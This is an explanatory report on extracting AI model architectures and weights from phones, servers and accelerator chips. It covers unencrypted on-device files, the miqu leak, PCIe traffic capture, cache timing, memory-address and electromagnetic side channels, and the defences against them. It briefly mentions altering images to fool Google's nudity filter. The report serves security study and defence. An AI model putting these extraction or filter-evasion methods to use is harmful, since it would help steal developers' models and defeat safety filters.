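The Android survey and NeuralHash are several years old, and phone makers have had time to respond. More recent evidence, mostly about small models, shows that some of the largest companies still ship them unencrypted.

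SafetyCore, which Google introduced in November 2024, is an Android service that blurs nude images in Google's messaging app. Guyomard and colleagues found its model on a Pixel 6 phone, unencrypted and in a standard format whose files carry a four-letter identifier. The model takes a three-colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Like the ResNet family of image classifiers, it contains residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A function maps each of the model's four outputs to the range from 0 to 1.

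The outputs also revealed something about how Google trained the model. When Guyomard and colleagues ran explicit and harmless pictures through it, the explicit ones pushed some outputs above 0.5. They concluded that the model makes several yes-or-no classifications at once and that Google had probably trained it with binary cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for such classifications. This helped them set up an attack that altered images to fool the filter.

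Apple's system models were similarly open. Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 files and recognised no encryption in any of them. Their automatic test sampled each weight file and checked whether the sample looked like ordinary numbers. For 43 of the 281 files that passed, the sample was a single repeated value, which is weak evidence that the weights were readable. They also needed format-specific tools to read many of the other files.

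They also recovered exact structures. Apple's text-message filter for Indian English has nine layers, while the one for American English is a different kind of network with 21 layers. Apple had already published a general description of how an iPhone detects "Hey Siri". The recovered files added the full layer map, including a five-layer transformer encoder with 163 possible outputs, and showed how Apple had compressed the weights.

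The American English filter takes as input text that other software has already converted into numbers. The researchers did not find that software in any file they recovered, so they had to invent a substitute to test the filter. Splitting a system across several components can therefore hide part of it, at least from someone who collects only the model files.

Apple seals its system software so that nobody can change these files unnoticed, but the seal does not stop anyone from reading them. Apple also declined a report that the files contain internal build labels, saying this did not cross a security boundary. Agyemang and colleagues studied small models for specific tasks. They do not report on Apple's on-device large language model, which may have stronger protection.

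Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reports that Chrome by default downloads Google's small language model, Gemini Nano, to desktop computers as a file of several gigabytes. *What does Gemini think about your brand?*, a blog post by the marketing firm DEJAN, gives the file's size as 3 gigabytes and says "the model definition is a secret".

The definition may not be very secret. A Hugging Face user posted a copy of Gemini Nano under the title *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, with a picture of what appeared to be its architecture and instructions for running it outside Chrome. This unauthorised upload of an early test version shows that somebody extracted the model, but the picture may be incomplete. Google has since given developers the engine that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome, which it announced in *On-device GenAI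 in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*. This evidence doesn't show how well Gemini Nano is protected on Android phones, where the hardware is different.

### Whether small models reveal the designs of large ones

A developer might reply that this matters little, because edge models are small and the valuable secrets are in the large models that never leave the data centre.

That is a good reply for many of the models above. The models Sun and colleagues list range from 60 kilobytes to 20 megabytes and mostly recognise faces and identity cards. NeuralHash used a published design, and SafetyCore resembles one. Nobody would learn much about a frontier language model from them.

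But even a small model can reveal how a company designs its larger ones. The layer that a company repeats 30 times in a small language model may be the same one it repeats 100 times in a large one, with bigger matrices. If so, a thief who extracts the small model learns how the company arranges attention and which activation function it prefers, but not how it chooses the sizes for a larger model or anything about parts that only the larger model has. Edge models are also growing. Gemini Nano's file in Chrome is about 150 times as large as the biggest model on Sun and colleagues' list.

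What an attacker learns from a small model applies to a large one only if both use the same ideas. This is most likely when a company develops one family of models in several sizes, because it can reuse its code and test ideas on the small models with little compute. It is less likely when the designers start from the limits of a phone. Gonzalez and Shivanna present Gemma 3n as a new architecture for on-device use. Its per-layer embeddings save fast memory, which is scarcer on a phone than in a data centre. Sanseviero and Ballantyne explain that its nested design offers developers a choice of sizes, which is useful when devices differ a lot. Google's largest models may or may not use either idea, and we can't tell from Gemma 3n.

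A small model trained to imitate a large model's answers doesn't need to share its architecture, because it learns only from the large model's output. But a drafter, a small model that proposes text for a large one to check, normally needs the same vocabulary of tokens as the large model. Extracting such a drafter would reveal that vocabulary, but little about the large model's layers.

Model names can hint at designs that a company hasn't described. DEJAN's *There’s a small army of on-device models coming to Chrome* lists a model called "GEMINI_XL_DRAFTER_24LAYER". Taken literally, the name describes a 24-layer drafter for a large version of Gemini, but this is a guess based on the name alone, and the model may never have shipped.

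Sometimes the maker publishes the design of its edge model. Google said in its announcement of Gemma 3n, quoted in the discussion *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?*, that the next generation of Gemini Nano would use the same architecture. Google kept Gemini Nano proprietary but released the same design in an open model. Perhaps it thought the design would leak anyway, or that outside developers' work on it was worth more than secrecy. Either way, extracting that generation of Gemini Nano would reveal much less about architecture than if Google had kept the design secret.

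A company with a valuable unpublished idea can leave it out of the models it ships if it accepts a worse edge product. This is harder for makers of cars and robots, because a car has to carry the model that drives it, while a chatbot company can keep its best model on a server. The carmaker may have larger models for research or training, but the design in the car is a large part of what competitors would want.

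### What a buyer may legally learn

Trade-secret law gives a company little protection against a customer who buys its product and takes it apart. In the United States, under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering is not an improper way to acquire a secret. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, allows people to learn secrets through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A competitor that buys a phone and works out a model's architecture can therefore generally use the idea, unless a patent covers it.

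Contracts can change this. Many software licences forbid reverse engineering, and American courts have enforced such terms in some cases. The EU directive can also allow them. How far they bind an ordinary consumer or a second-hand buyer depends on the contract and the country.

Copyright law also protects the code that implements an architecture, but not the architecture as an idea. Copying that code is different from learning how it works. EU law lets a lawful user decompile a program without permission mainly to make other software work with it. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, with exceptions, so encryption that an expert can break quickly may still help a company in court.

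## Servers that the model's owner does not control

The largest models are too big for a phone or a car, so they run on servers. The company that trained the model often rents those servers or installs the model on a customer's servers. A server is unsecured if anyone the model's owner does not trust can administer it or physically reach it. Even a server in a locked, guarded building is unsecured if someone the owner does not trust has the keys.

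### Who can reach a server

Cloud companies usually divide one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and rent these to different customers. The software that runs the virtual machines, called the hypervisor, ordinarily controls all of their memory. A cloud administrator who controls the hypervisor can copy a virtual machine's memory while a model is running in it, without logging in to the virtual machine. The copy includes the model's weights, configuration and inference code.

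Administrators also have a set of management tools, the control plane, for shutting services down, duplicating them and changing their security settings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that administrators typically keep these tools even if the provider locks its staff out of customers' virtual machines. A provider can restrict the control plane too. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to give its own operators no access, and a third party checked this, but such restrictions are generally hard for outsiders to verify.

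Technicians, cleaners and visitors usually have no password, but they can touch the machine. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect model weights, notes that access to the room is enough, even if their work has nothing to do with the sensitive system. At Sumitomo Mitsui's London bank, attackers posing as night cleaners attached devices that recorded what people typed. Encrypting a model server's disk does not stop someone who uses such a device to capture the password. With better equipment, an intruder can also tap the connections between chips, including the one between a processor and its memory.

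Some customers run the model on their own premises, under a licence that may cost a million dollars a year. Such a customer has administrator rights, physical access to the servers and plenty of time. During plaintext inference, the customer can read everything, and it has a motive to copy the model because it could then run the copy without paying for a licence.

Other tenants, the cloud customers whose programs share the same chip, have the least access. The hypervisor keeps them out of the model's memory, so they cannot read the weights or code directly. They can only measure how the model's activity affects the shared hardware.

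### The miqu leak

The best-known leak from a customer did not require an attack on any hardware. On or about 28 January 2024, someone using the name Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day.

According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, users soon suspected that the model came from the French company Mistral, because it took requests in the same format as Mistral's models and "miqu" looked like an abbreviation of "Mistral quantized". Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had made it by retraining Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

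Although the model was old, it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most early tests by users, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster credit Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal. In the resulting thread, *Might consider attribution*, people asked him for the full-precision weights, since the leaked ones were quantised.

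The leaked copy carried a watermark, which can help a company trace a leak but did not prevent this one. A competitor probably learned little about architecture from it, because the model used Llama 2's architecture, which Meta had already published. A new architecture would have leaked along with the weights.

### Rebuilding a model from the traffic to its graphics card

A supplier can make copying harder by encrypting the customer's disk and running the software in a protected area of the processor, so that the customer's staff never see a readable file. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) assumed that the supplier had taken both measures and that the graphics card was also secure. They attacked the unencrypted connection between the processor and the graphics card.

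A processor sends the graphics card the model's weights, a small program for each kind of operation, and commands that start the operations one by one. Zhu and colleagues recorded this traffic while a model classified a single image. For one small model they captured 1,077,756 packets, of which only about 20,000 were useful to them, and many had arrived out of order.

The traffic does not include the layers' names, so before the attack the researchers ran known models and recorded which graphics-card program belonged to which type of layer. During the attack, they identified the layers by looking up each captured program in this record. They found the connections between layers by following memory addresses. If one operation writes its results where another reads its inputs, the first feeds the second. The layer sizes were at fixed positions in the commands.

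The researchers recovered the weights last, partly because they needed the architecture to find them. The commands did not include a length for the largest blocks of weights, so the researchers had to calculate it from the architecture. For example, a convolution, the standard layer for images, slides small filters across a picture. A convolution with 3 by 3 filters, 256 input channels and 512 output channels has 3 × 3 × 256 × 512 = 1,179,648 weights.

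Zhu and colleagues tested three image models of about 270,000 to 15 million parameters on three NVIDIA cards. Rebuilding a model took 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, every copy had exactly the same accuracy as its original. The copies lacked dropout and the training settings, as any copy of a finished model would.

These models were tiny by current standards, but their size still made their traffic hard to record. The recording device could store 4 gigabytes in each direction, and a 500-megabyte version of VGG16 produced slightly more than that. If traffic grew in proportion, Mistral 7B would produce over 100 gigabytes. But this limit protects the weights more than the architecture. The tested models needed only between 139 and 1,011 commands to start their operations, so an attacker who wanted just the architecture could in principle avoid recording the weights.

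The lookup works because most developers use standard programs from the maker of the graphics card. If a company invented a new kind of layer and wrote its own program for it, that program would not be in the collection. The attacker would still have captured the program, but would have to work out what it does. Liu and colleagues, who built the decompiler BTD, complained of a lack of tools for taking such programs apart.

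The obvious defence is to encrypt the connection. Ordinary graphics cards could not do this in 2020, but some newer ones, such as NVIDIA's H100, can do it as part of confidential computing.

### What another tenant can learn from the cache

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and programs on the same chip often share one. They cannot read each other's entries, but a program can fill part of the cache with its own data, wait, and then time how long it takes to read the data back. A delay means that another program used that part of the cache during the wait.

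In *Cache Telepathy* (2018), Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas used such timings to estimate the sizes of the matrices in a neural network. Software multiplies large matrices in blocks that fit into the cache, so an attacker who knows the block size can estimate a matrix's size by counting the blocks. For example, if each block covers 500 columns and the program works through six blocks, the matrix has between 2,501 and 3,000 columns.

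The attacker can narrow such a range because each layer has to fit the one before it. For one layer of the image network ResNet-50, the timings showed only that one dimension was between 68 and 384. That dimension had to equal the number of outputs of the previous layer, which the attacker had measured as 118, multiplied by the square of the filter's width. A width of 2 would give 472, which is above the range, so the width had to be 1.

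In the published version of the paper, Yan and colleagues report that the attack reduced the possible architectures for VGG-16 from more than 5.4 × 10¹² to 16, and for ResNet-50 from more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. The starting numbers depend heavily on which architectures count as possible, and the 2018 preprint gave more than 10³⁵ for VGG-16. The final numbers are more informative, because an attacker can train 16 small image networks and keep the one that behaves most like the original. With a different mathematical library, Intel's MKL, the attack left 64 candidates for VGG-16 and 6,144 for ResNet-50.

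The attack has several limits:

- It works on models that run on an ordinary processor, which was common in 2018. Large language models now usually run on graphics chips, so their matrix multiplications leave no such pattern in the processor's cache.
- Yan and colleagues tested it on one four-core workstation, with attacker and victim under the same operating system. They relied on earlier research for the claim that an attacker can get onto the same chip as a chosen victim in a real cloud.
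- The search considered only conventional sizes, such as filter counts in multiples of 64, so it could miss an unusual design.

RAND considers graphics chips more vulnerable to side channels because they are relatively new, and cites research in which information leaked between programs or between chips in the same system.

The attack also requires the victim to use a known library, because the attacker has to choose in advance which library functions to watch. A compiled model contains no such library. DeepCache, an attack by Chen and colleagues, instead uses the distinctive loops of compiled code, which read memory in a repeating pattern that is visible in the cache.

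DeepCache separates one operation from the next with a neural network that learns to reproduce whatever pattern is currently repeating. When the network suddenly fails, a new operation has probably begun. DeepCache then compares each operation it has separated with a database of 372 operations from 28 image models. The researchers tested it on VGG16 and ResNet18, using two compilers. In one example, it recovered a convolution with 3 by 3 filters and 256 channels in and out, followed by the activation function, a step that shrinks the image, and another convolution with 512 output channels. As with Hermes, an operation unlike anything in the database would be much harder to identify.

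DeepCache worked better on the large cache shared by all the processor's cores than on the small cache of a single core. Some compiled operations read 64 kilobytes through a 32-kilobyte cache, so they constantly push out their own data and leave no clear pattern in the small cache. This result is bad for defenders because a tenant on a different core can reach the shared cache.

A cloud provider can stop these attacks by never letting different customers share a machine, but it then gets less work out of its hardware. Yan and colleagues suggest giving each program its own part of the cache as a cheaper alternative.

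### How a server differs from an edge device

Unlike the owner of a phone, someone attacking a cloud server usually has to get past a lock or misuse the access their job gives them, and may leave a record. A contract can forbid a hosting company or customer from examining the model, and a business with a reputation and assets has more to lose from a lawsuit than an anonymous phone owner.

Locks and logs help much less when the customer hosts the model, because the customer owns the building and keeps the logs. The supplier may never learn that someone examined the machine. Apart from the contract, the supplier is in much the same position as if the model ran on a customer's phone.

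Servers also hold more valuable models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, compared with at most 8 billion for Gemma 3n. A company that keeps its best design off phones still has to put it on a server to sell access. So an attacker may have fewer chances to attack a server than a phone, but gains far more from a single success.

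### Splitting a model over many machines

Splitting a large model over several machines limits what a technician can get by tapping one of them, but it does not help against an administrator who controls them all.

Engineers can split a model by giving each machine a run of consecutive layers. If four machines share the 32 layers of Mistral 7B, each holds eight. Someone who copies one machine gets about a quarter of the weights, but they learn the design of the other 24 layers too, because all the layers have the same structure. They may not learn the total number of layers, or the size of the vocabulary if the embedding matrix is on another machine.

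Engineers can also split every matrix across the four machines, so that each holds a 1,024 by 4,096 piece of every query matrix and a 256 by 4,096 piece of every key matrix. An attacker would still see the model's width of 4,096 and the four-to-one ratio that reveals grouped-query attention. To get the other sizes, the attacker would multiply by the number of machines, which the software normally needs in order to combine their results.

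Splitting a model across machines hides more of its design if its layers differ. For example, Gemma 3n uses activation sparsity only in its first ten layers, so someone with access to only the later layers would see at most an unused setting for it. But inference software commonly gives every machine the same code and the complete configuration file, which would undo the benefit. To hide the design this way, a developer has to remove everything that each machine does not need.

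The machines also have to exchange intermediate results, which gives an attacker more connections to tap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the AI chip as a single device and leave the security of these connections out of their analysis. An attacker with repeated access could perhaps collect the model piece by piece. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest recovering a few layers at a time and joining them when a model is too large for their recording device, but they did not try it.

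Splitting a model across machines probably protects its weights roughly in proportion to the number of machines, but it probably does very little to hide a repetitive architecture. I infer this from arithmetic, and I know of no experiment that tests splitting as a way to keep a design secret.

### The rule that weights stay on servers

RAND's study sets out five levels of security for the weights of frontier models. From the second level up, an organisation must store weights only on servers, not on local devices such as laptops, and nobody may copy them into an ordinary file on an arbitrary computer.

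One reason for this rule is that people take laptops home, to airports and to hotel rooms, where an attacker can reach them without getting past the company's guards. A thief needs only one badly protected copy, however well the company guards the rest. Many other controls also require keeping the weights on a few monitored systems, since a company cannot log access to a copy it does not know about.

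But the second level does not cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at that level. It also permits ordinary cloud servers shared with other organisations. The third level forbids such sharing, which would stop the cache attacks described above, and lets staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND first requires confidential computing, which would protect the weights while the model runs, at the fourth level. A model that never leaves a server can therefore still leak through a customer's employee, as Mistral's did, or through the traffic to a graphics card.

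RAND wrote the rule for weights and left architecture out of its study, partly because it considers architecture harder to protect. An architecture takes little space to describe, and more people need to know it, including the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run faster. A company can keep every copy of its weights on a server and still have the code that defines the architecture on hundreds of laptops.

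## What leaks from a closed chip or encrypted memory

Some processors encrypt everything they send to memory and give outsiders no way to read what is inside them. An attacker who opens a machine with one of these processors cannot simply copy the configuration file, the code or the weights. But for every layer, the processor still has to fetch weights, compute and store the results. Someone with the right equipment can observe how much data moves, which addresses the processor accesses and how long each step takes. All of this depends on the architecture, so an attacker may be able to infer the design without reading the contents of memory.

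### Reading a layer from its memory traffic

A processor has little memory of its own, so it keeps all but the smallest models in separate memory chips. To fetch a weight, it sends the memory an address. Encryption scrambles the data at that address but usually leaves the address itself unencrypted, because the memory uses the address to find the data.

Hua, Zhang and Suh exploited this in 2018, in one of the earliest side-channel attacks on neural networks. They attacked image models on an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks, and assumed that all data in memory were encrypted. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), describes the method. The observer records the time and address of each access and whether it is a read or a write. A layer writes its output to memory, and the next layer begins by reading it, so the first read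 of a newly written address marks the start of a new layer. Addresses that the chip only reads hold weights. The observer counts the addresses of each kind to find the sizes of the layer's input, output and weights.

In *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava express the rest of the attack as a few equations. Take a convolution with square filters, and suppose that every value takes up one byte and there are no biases. The observer knows from the previous layer that the input is 56 by 56 points with 64 channels (numbers for each point). The chip reads 73,728 bytes of weights and writes 401,408 bytes of output. If the filters are *f* points wide and the output is *w* points wide with *d* channels, then:

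- *f*² × 64 × *d* = 73,728, so *f*² × *d* = 1,152
- *w*² × *d* = 401,408

Only eight filter widths give a whole number of channels:

| Filter width *f* | Output channels *d* | *w*² | Output width *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,152 | 348.4 | not a whole number |
| 2 | 288 | 1,393.8 | not a whole number |
| 3 | 128 | 3,136 | 56 |
| 4 | 72 | 5,575.1 | not a whole number |
| 6 | 32 | 12,544 | 112 |
| 8 | 18 | 22,300.4 | not a whole number |
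| 12 | 8 | 50,176 | 224 |
| 24 | 2 | 200,704 | 448 |

The output's width, *w*, is (56 − *f* + *p*)/*s* + 1, where *s* is the number of points the filter moves at each step and *p* is the padding, the number of blank points the layer adds to the input's width. Padding is always less than the filter's width, *f*, so *w* is at most 56, the input's width. That leaves a 3 by 3 filter with 128 output channels. The same formula then gives *s* = 1 and *p* = 2, so the filter moves one point at a time and the layer adds one blank point on each side.

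The equations do not always have a single solution. The second layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, has a 27 by 27 input with 96 channels. Hua and colleagues found two structures that fit its traffic. One has 5 by 5 filters and 256 output channels, then a pooling step that shrinks the image to 13 by 13. The other has 10 by 10 filters, 64 output channels and a 26 by 26 output. Both read 614,400 weights and write 43,264 values. The attack also uses each layer's running time to reject candidates, but that helps little here because the first structure needs only about 8 per cent more multiplications than the second.

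For the whole of AlexNet, 24 candidate architectures remained. An attacker can train them all and keep the best, which may not be the original. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava think a mismatch hardly matters to an attacker who only wants an accurate network. The uncertainty about which design is the original might slightly reassure a developer who wants to keep a particular design idea secret.

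A network with many layers can still leave few candidates if its structure repeats. SqueezeNet, a later image network, repeats one kind of module eight times. Hua and colleagues assumed that all the modules had the same structure, which left only nine candidates. Some accelerators also reuse data inside the chip in characteristic ways, and *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) proposes using these patterns to narrow the list further.

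To see the memory addresses, an attacker has to tap the wires to the memory, control the operating system or hide a malicious circuit in the hardware. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues call such access a strong assumption in *On Implementation-level Security of Edge-based Machine Learning Models*. The assumption is weaker when the attacker owns the device or administers the server.

### When the traffic also reveals weights

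If a chip carries out the same operations every time, it accesses the same memory addresses whatever the weights are, so the addresses reveal the architecture but not the weights.

Some accelerators break this rule to save memory. Many layers replace negative results with zero, and these chips don't store the zeros. Suppose a filter computes 0.5*x* − 1. An attacker who slowly raises the input *x* sees the chip start storing a result when *x* passes 2, and learns that the bias is −2 times the weight. Hua and colleagues used this method to recover the ratios of weights to biases in AlexNet's first layer. According to Batina and colleagues, Hua's team did not investigate deeper layers. A chip designer can close this leak by storing zeros like any other number, but the chip then loses the memory savings.

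### Timing without addresses

An attacker who cannot see memory addresses may still learn about a network from timing alone. Batina and colleagues describe an attack by Duddu and colleagues that estimates a network's depth from how long it takes to produce an output. The attackers then searched for a network of that depth that behaved like the original, and got within 5 per cent of its accuracy. This gave them a substitute rather than the original network, and they needed a copy of the victim's hardware to interpret the times.

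Shared graphics chips leak more detail because they switch rapidly between customers' programs. In Leaky DNN, a 2020 attack that Mohammadi and colleagues review, the attacker runs many tiny programs on the same chip. This slows down the victim's layers, so the attacker can measure each one more times. Neural networks trained on known models then convert the delays into layer types and sizes. The attacker corrects errors using common design rules, such as that a pooling layer usually comes after a convolution. The attack reconstructed two conventional image networks, VGG16 and ZFNet. With an unusual design, the design rules could introduce more errors than they fix.

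### What it costs to hide the traffic

The most thorough defence against address leaks is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which moves and re-encrypts data at every access so that an observer learns almost nothing about which item the program accessed. According to Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, ORAM needs at least log *N* memory accesses for each one in the original program, where *N* is the number of addresses. For Mistral 7B, with a separate address for each of its 7.24 billion weights, that minimum would be about 33. Running a model consists largely of fetching weights, so they consider ORAM impractical for this purpose. ORAM also doesn't hide the total number of accesses unless the program adds fake ones.

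*Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ORAM slows down one small part of a model. A language model looks up each token in its embedding matrix, so anyone who sees which row it reads can identify the token. ORAM made this lookup about 200 times slower for a 256-token prompt. In recommendation models, which look up facts about users in a similar way, ORAM made the lookup 40 times slower on average.

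Umar and colleagues found a method with much lower overhead for GPT-2, an older language model. They replaced the table with a small network that computes the row, using the same memory accesses for every token. The complete model ran only 2 to 5 per cent slower than an unprotected one, with comparable output. The method protects the user's text, but they assume that the architecture doesn't need hiding. An observer learns nothing about the input from an access pattern that never changes, but can still see the layers, which look the same on every run.

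Hiding the architecture requires a memory access pattern that does not follow the layers. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava propose shuffling only the data used near each boundary between layers. The chip reads these data into its internal memory and writes them back, encrypted, in a random order. It also scatters the whole model across memory once, before the model runs, and adds dummy reads and writes around the boundaries. An observer can then see only roughly where a layer ends and has to consider every possible position.

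The defence was tested in a simulation of four small networks with four to eight layers each. Without it, the attack left between one and eight possible structures. With all three techniques, the number grew by many orders of magnitude. The defence increased memory accesses by an average of 4 to 39 per cent, depending on how much data the chip shuffled, and by 88 per cent in the worst case.

They also argue that the relative overhead does not rise for larger networks, because each shuffle covers a fixed amount of data. For the same reason, the protection weakens as networks grow. One layer of Mistral 7B has 218 million weights, so an observer who is unsure of the boundary by a few hundred addresses still knows the layer's size to within a few parts in a million. Many combinations of dimensions would fit, but few would use the round numbers that designers like, such as 4,096. The shuffled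 region also has to stay in the same position from run to run. The true boundary always lies inside it, so an observer who saw the region in many positions could narrow down the boundary from where they overlap.

A developer could also make different designs look alike by adding unnecessary work. For example, to hide Mistral 7B's grouped-query attention, the chip could read dummy weights until the key and value matrices appeared as large as the query matrix. That would add about 25 million weights to each layer's 218 million, or 11.5 per cent more traffic. But the chip would also have to store dummy keys and values for every token, which would cancel the memory saving from grouped-query attention.

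### How power use and radio emission reveal a model

A chip draws more current when more of its transistors switch, and changing currents produce a weak electromagnetic field. An attacker can measure the current with a sensor on the power line, or the field with a small probe held near the chip. Both methods work even if the chip never sends anything to outside memory.

Researchers call such a recording a trace, and there are two main ways to use it. The simpler is to look at its shape. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that a convolution appears as a repetitive pattern with characteristic peaks, while ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, produces sharp spikes. A single trace can therefore show the order of the layers and roughly how long each takes, though this is harder on chips that do many things at once.

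Attackers use statistics to find weights. On many chips, the signal is stronger when a value has more ones in binary. Suppose an attacker knows the input is 3 and wants to know whether the weight is 5 or 6. The product would be 15 (1111 in binary) or 18 (10010), so a weight of 5 should give the stronger signal. With an input of 5, the product would be 25 (11001) or 30 (11110), so a weight of 6 should give the stronger signal. Real signals are noisy, so the attacker repeats this for many inputs and keeps the guess whose predictions best match the measurements.

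### CSI-NN: small networks on microcontrollers

*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) used both methods to recover almost everything about small networks running on two microcontrollers, the simple processors in devices such as wearables and cameras. The attacker has to get a probe close to the chip and know the inputs, which can be random, but needs no training data.

In a trace of one network with four layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons (units that each compute one output), the layers are easy to tell apart, and a closer view shows individual multiplications. Timing also reveals the activation function. ReLU took about 9.8 microseconds, while two smoother functions, sigmoid and tanh, averaged 163 and 208 microseconds. The sigmoid and tanh ranges overlapped, so the attacker needs several measurements to distinguish them.

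The attacker then recovers the weights neuron by neuron, from the first layer to the last. Guessing a whole 32-bit weight at once could take over four billion guesses, so Batina and colleagues recovered each weight one byte at a time, with at most 256 possibilities per byte. Small errors in the recovered weights did not affect the network's accuracy. They say that the effort grows in proportion to the size of the network, but this network has only 3,100 weights between its layers. The method also depends on a processor that does one operation at a time.

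### TPUXtract: layer settings on Google's Edge TPU

The Edge TPU is a low-power Google chip that runs neural networks on devices and carries out many operations in parallel. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to recover the settings of every layer, including the layer type, the number of nodes and filters, the filter sizes, strides and padding, and the activation function.

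The attacker compares the first layer's signal with 5,000 signatures of possible layers, then uses the best match to help choose another 5,000 for the second layer, and so on. A ten-layer network takes 50,000 comparisons this way, whereas checking every complete network with 5,000 possibilities per layer would take about 10³⁷.

NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* reports that the technique recreated a model with 99.91 per cent accuracy. The paper's abstract lists layer settings but not weights, so the figure is presumably the share of settings the technique got right. A thief would still have to train the network. The researchers reported the weakness to Google, and NC State quotes one of them calling countermeasures the next step.

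The attacker needs to be physically near the chip, which is not hard if they have bought the device. The chip can also leak what a user is doing with it. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, uses the chip's emissions to recover the model's inputs.

### BarraCUDA: weights on Nvidia Jetson boards

Nvidia's Jetson boards contain a small graphics chip and run models in products such as robots and cameras. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights and biases from two of them, the Jetson Nano and the newer Orin Nano, while they ran a variant of the image network EfficientNet.

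A graphics chip cannot compute a whole convolution at once, so it adds up the products in stages. Each partial sum depends on only a few weights. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous sum can therefore guess the next weight and check the guess against the traces.

The attacker must be able to open the device, place a probe on it and record it many times with known inputs. If the weights are stored as 8-bit whole numbers, the attacker must also be able to choose the inputs. They need an identical board to practise on, and they must already know the model's architecture.

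Measuring the older board took 10 days and, according to Mohammadi and colleagues, about 15 million traces. Aligning the traces took another day or two because the timing of the chip's operations varies. On the newer board, each step took only one day. After that, extracting each weight took five or six minutes. The work is easy to divide among many computers, and Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues think well-funded attackers could extract models of moderate size. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised customers to prevent physical access, but a company that sells robots to the public can hardly keep buyers from accessing the hardware.

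The missing first step, recovering the architecture, is possible on the same board. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) describes recovering architectures from the emissions of a Jetson Nano, where several places on the chip leaked the information. The experimenters made the attack easier by running the graphics chip at 76 megahertz instead of its maximum of 920, and by having the board signal when each run was about to begin. Their equipment took about 13 measurements per clock cycle at that speed, but would have taken only one at full speed.

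### Noise, masks and metal boxes

The usual defences against these attacks come from cryptography, where engineers have spent decades keeping chips from leaking secret keys. Several of these defences protect a model's weights much better than its architecture.

Masking can hide a model's weights without hiding its architecture. The chip adds a random number to each secret value before computing with it and removes the effect afterwards, so the signal no longer depends on the real weight. But the chip still runs the same layers in the same order, and may take longer over each one in a way an attacker can learn to recognise. Computing a layer's neurons in random order makes it harder to find a particular weight, but doesn't change the number of neurons.

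Adding electrical noise slows both kinds of attack, though by different amounts of time. Doubling the noise generally means an attacker needs about four times as many traces. The BarraCUDA attack on the older board would then take 40 days of measurement instead of 10. An attacker who could read the order of the layers from one trace would need four, which might take a few seconds.

To hide the architecture, a chip has to make different layers look alike. One way is to make every operation take the same time. On Batina and colleagues' microcontroller, the slowest measurement for tanh was 221 microseconds. If ReLU had to take that long too, it would be over 22 times slower. In their network with 150 neurons, this would add about 32 milliseconds to each answer, which is acceptable for a wristband but perhaps not for a car. The trace would still show the number of neurons.

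Balanced logic makes the circuit switch the same number of bits whatever it computes, which gives a more uniform signal but requires a larger, slower chip. Metal shielding and power-line filters hardly affect speed but add cost and bulk. Mohammadi and colleagues say that military and industrial equipment commonly uses them. The owner of a phone or camera can remove its shield, so shielding helps mainly if the device can detect the removal or the whole machine is in a shielded room.

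The survey describes the overhead of these defences without giving figures. For example, it says that noise increases power use, and that masking causes delays and a moderate increase in power use. The overhead of protecting a large model this way is therefore hard to estimate. The percentage overheads available for hiding memory traffic come from simulations of small networks or, for GPT-2, from protecting something other than the architecture.

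### Why the architecture falls first

An architecture takes very little information to describe, as the comparison of file sizes showed, so a slow and noisy channel can be enough to reveal it. The architecture is also the same in every run, so an attacker can record a hundred runs with different inputs and average them to make the pattern of layers clearer. To find weights, the attacker has to keep the runs separate and know the input to each one.

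Attackers also need the architecture to extract the weights. Without it, they don't know which multiplication a piece of the trace belongs to, or what a correct guess should look like. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) reviews 27 attacks that use power, timing or electromagnetic signals. Every attack that extracted weights either recovered the architecture first or assumed that the attacker knew it. Several attacks that recovered the architecture worked even when the attacker didn't know the input.

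Errors make weights even harder to extract. To guess a weight in the second layer, the attacker needs the first layer's output, which they calculate from the weights already recovered. Mistakes in those weights therefore spread to later layers. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues simulated this and concluded that current methods are not efficient at extracting weights.

At BarraCUDA's rate of one weight every six minutes, a single process would need over 11 years to recover a million weights, though a thousand computers could finish in about four days. For Mistral 7B's 7.24 billion weights, the same thousand computers would need 83 years. Faster software could cut these times a lot, but errors would still build up from layer to layer.

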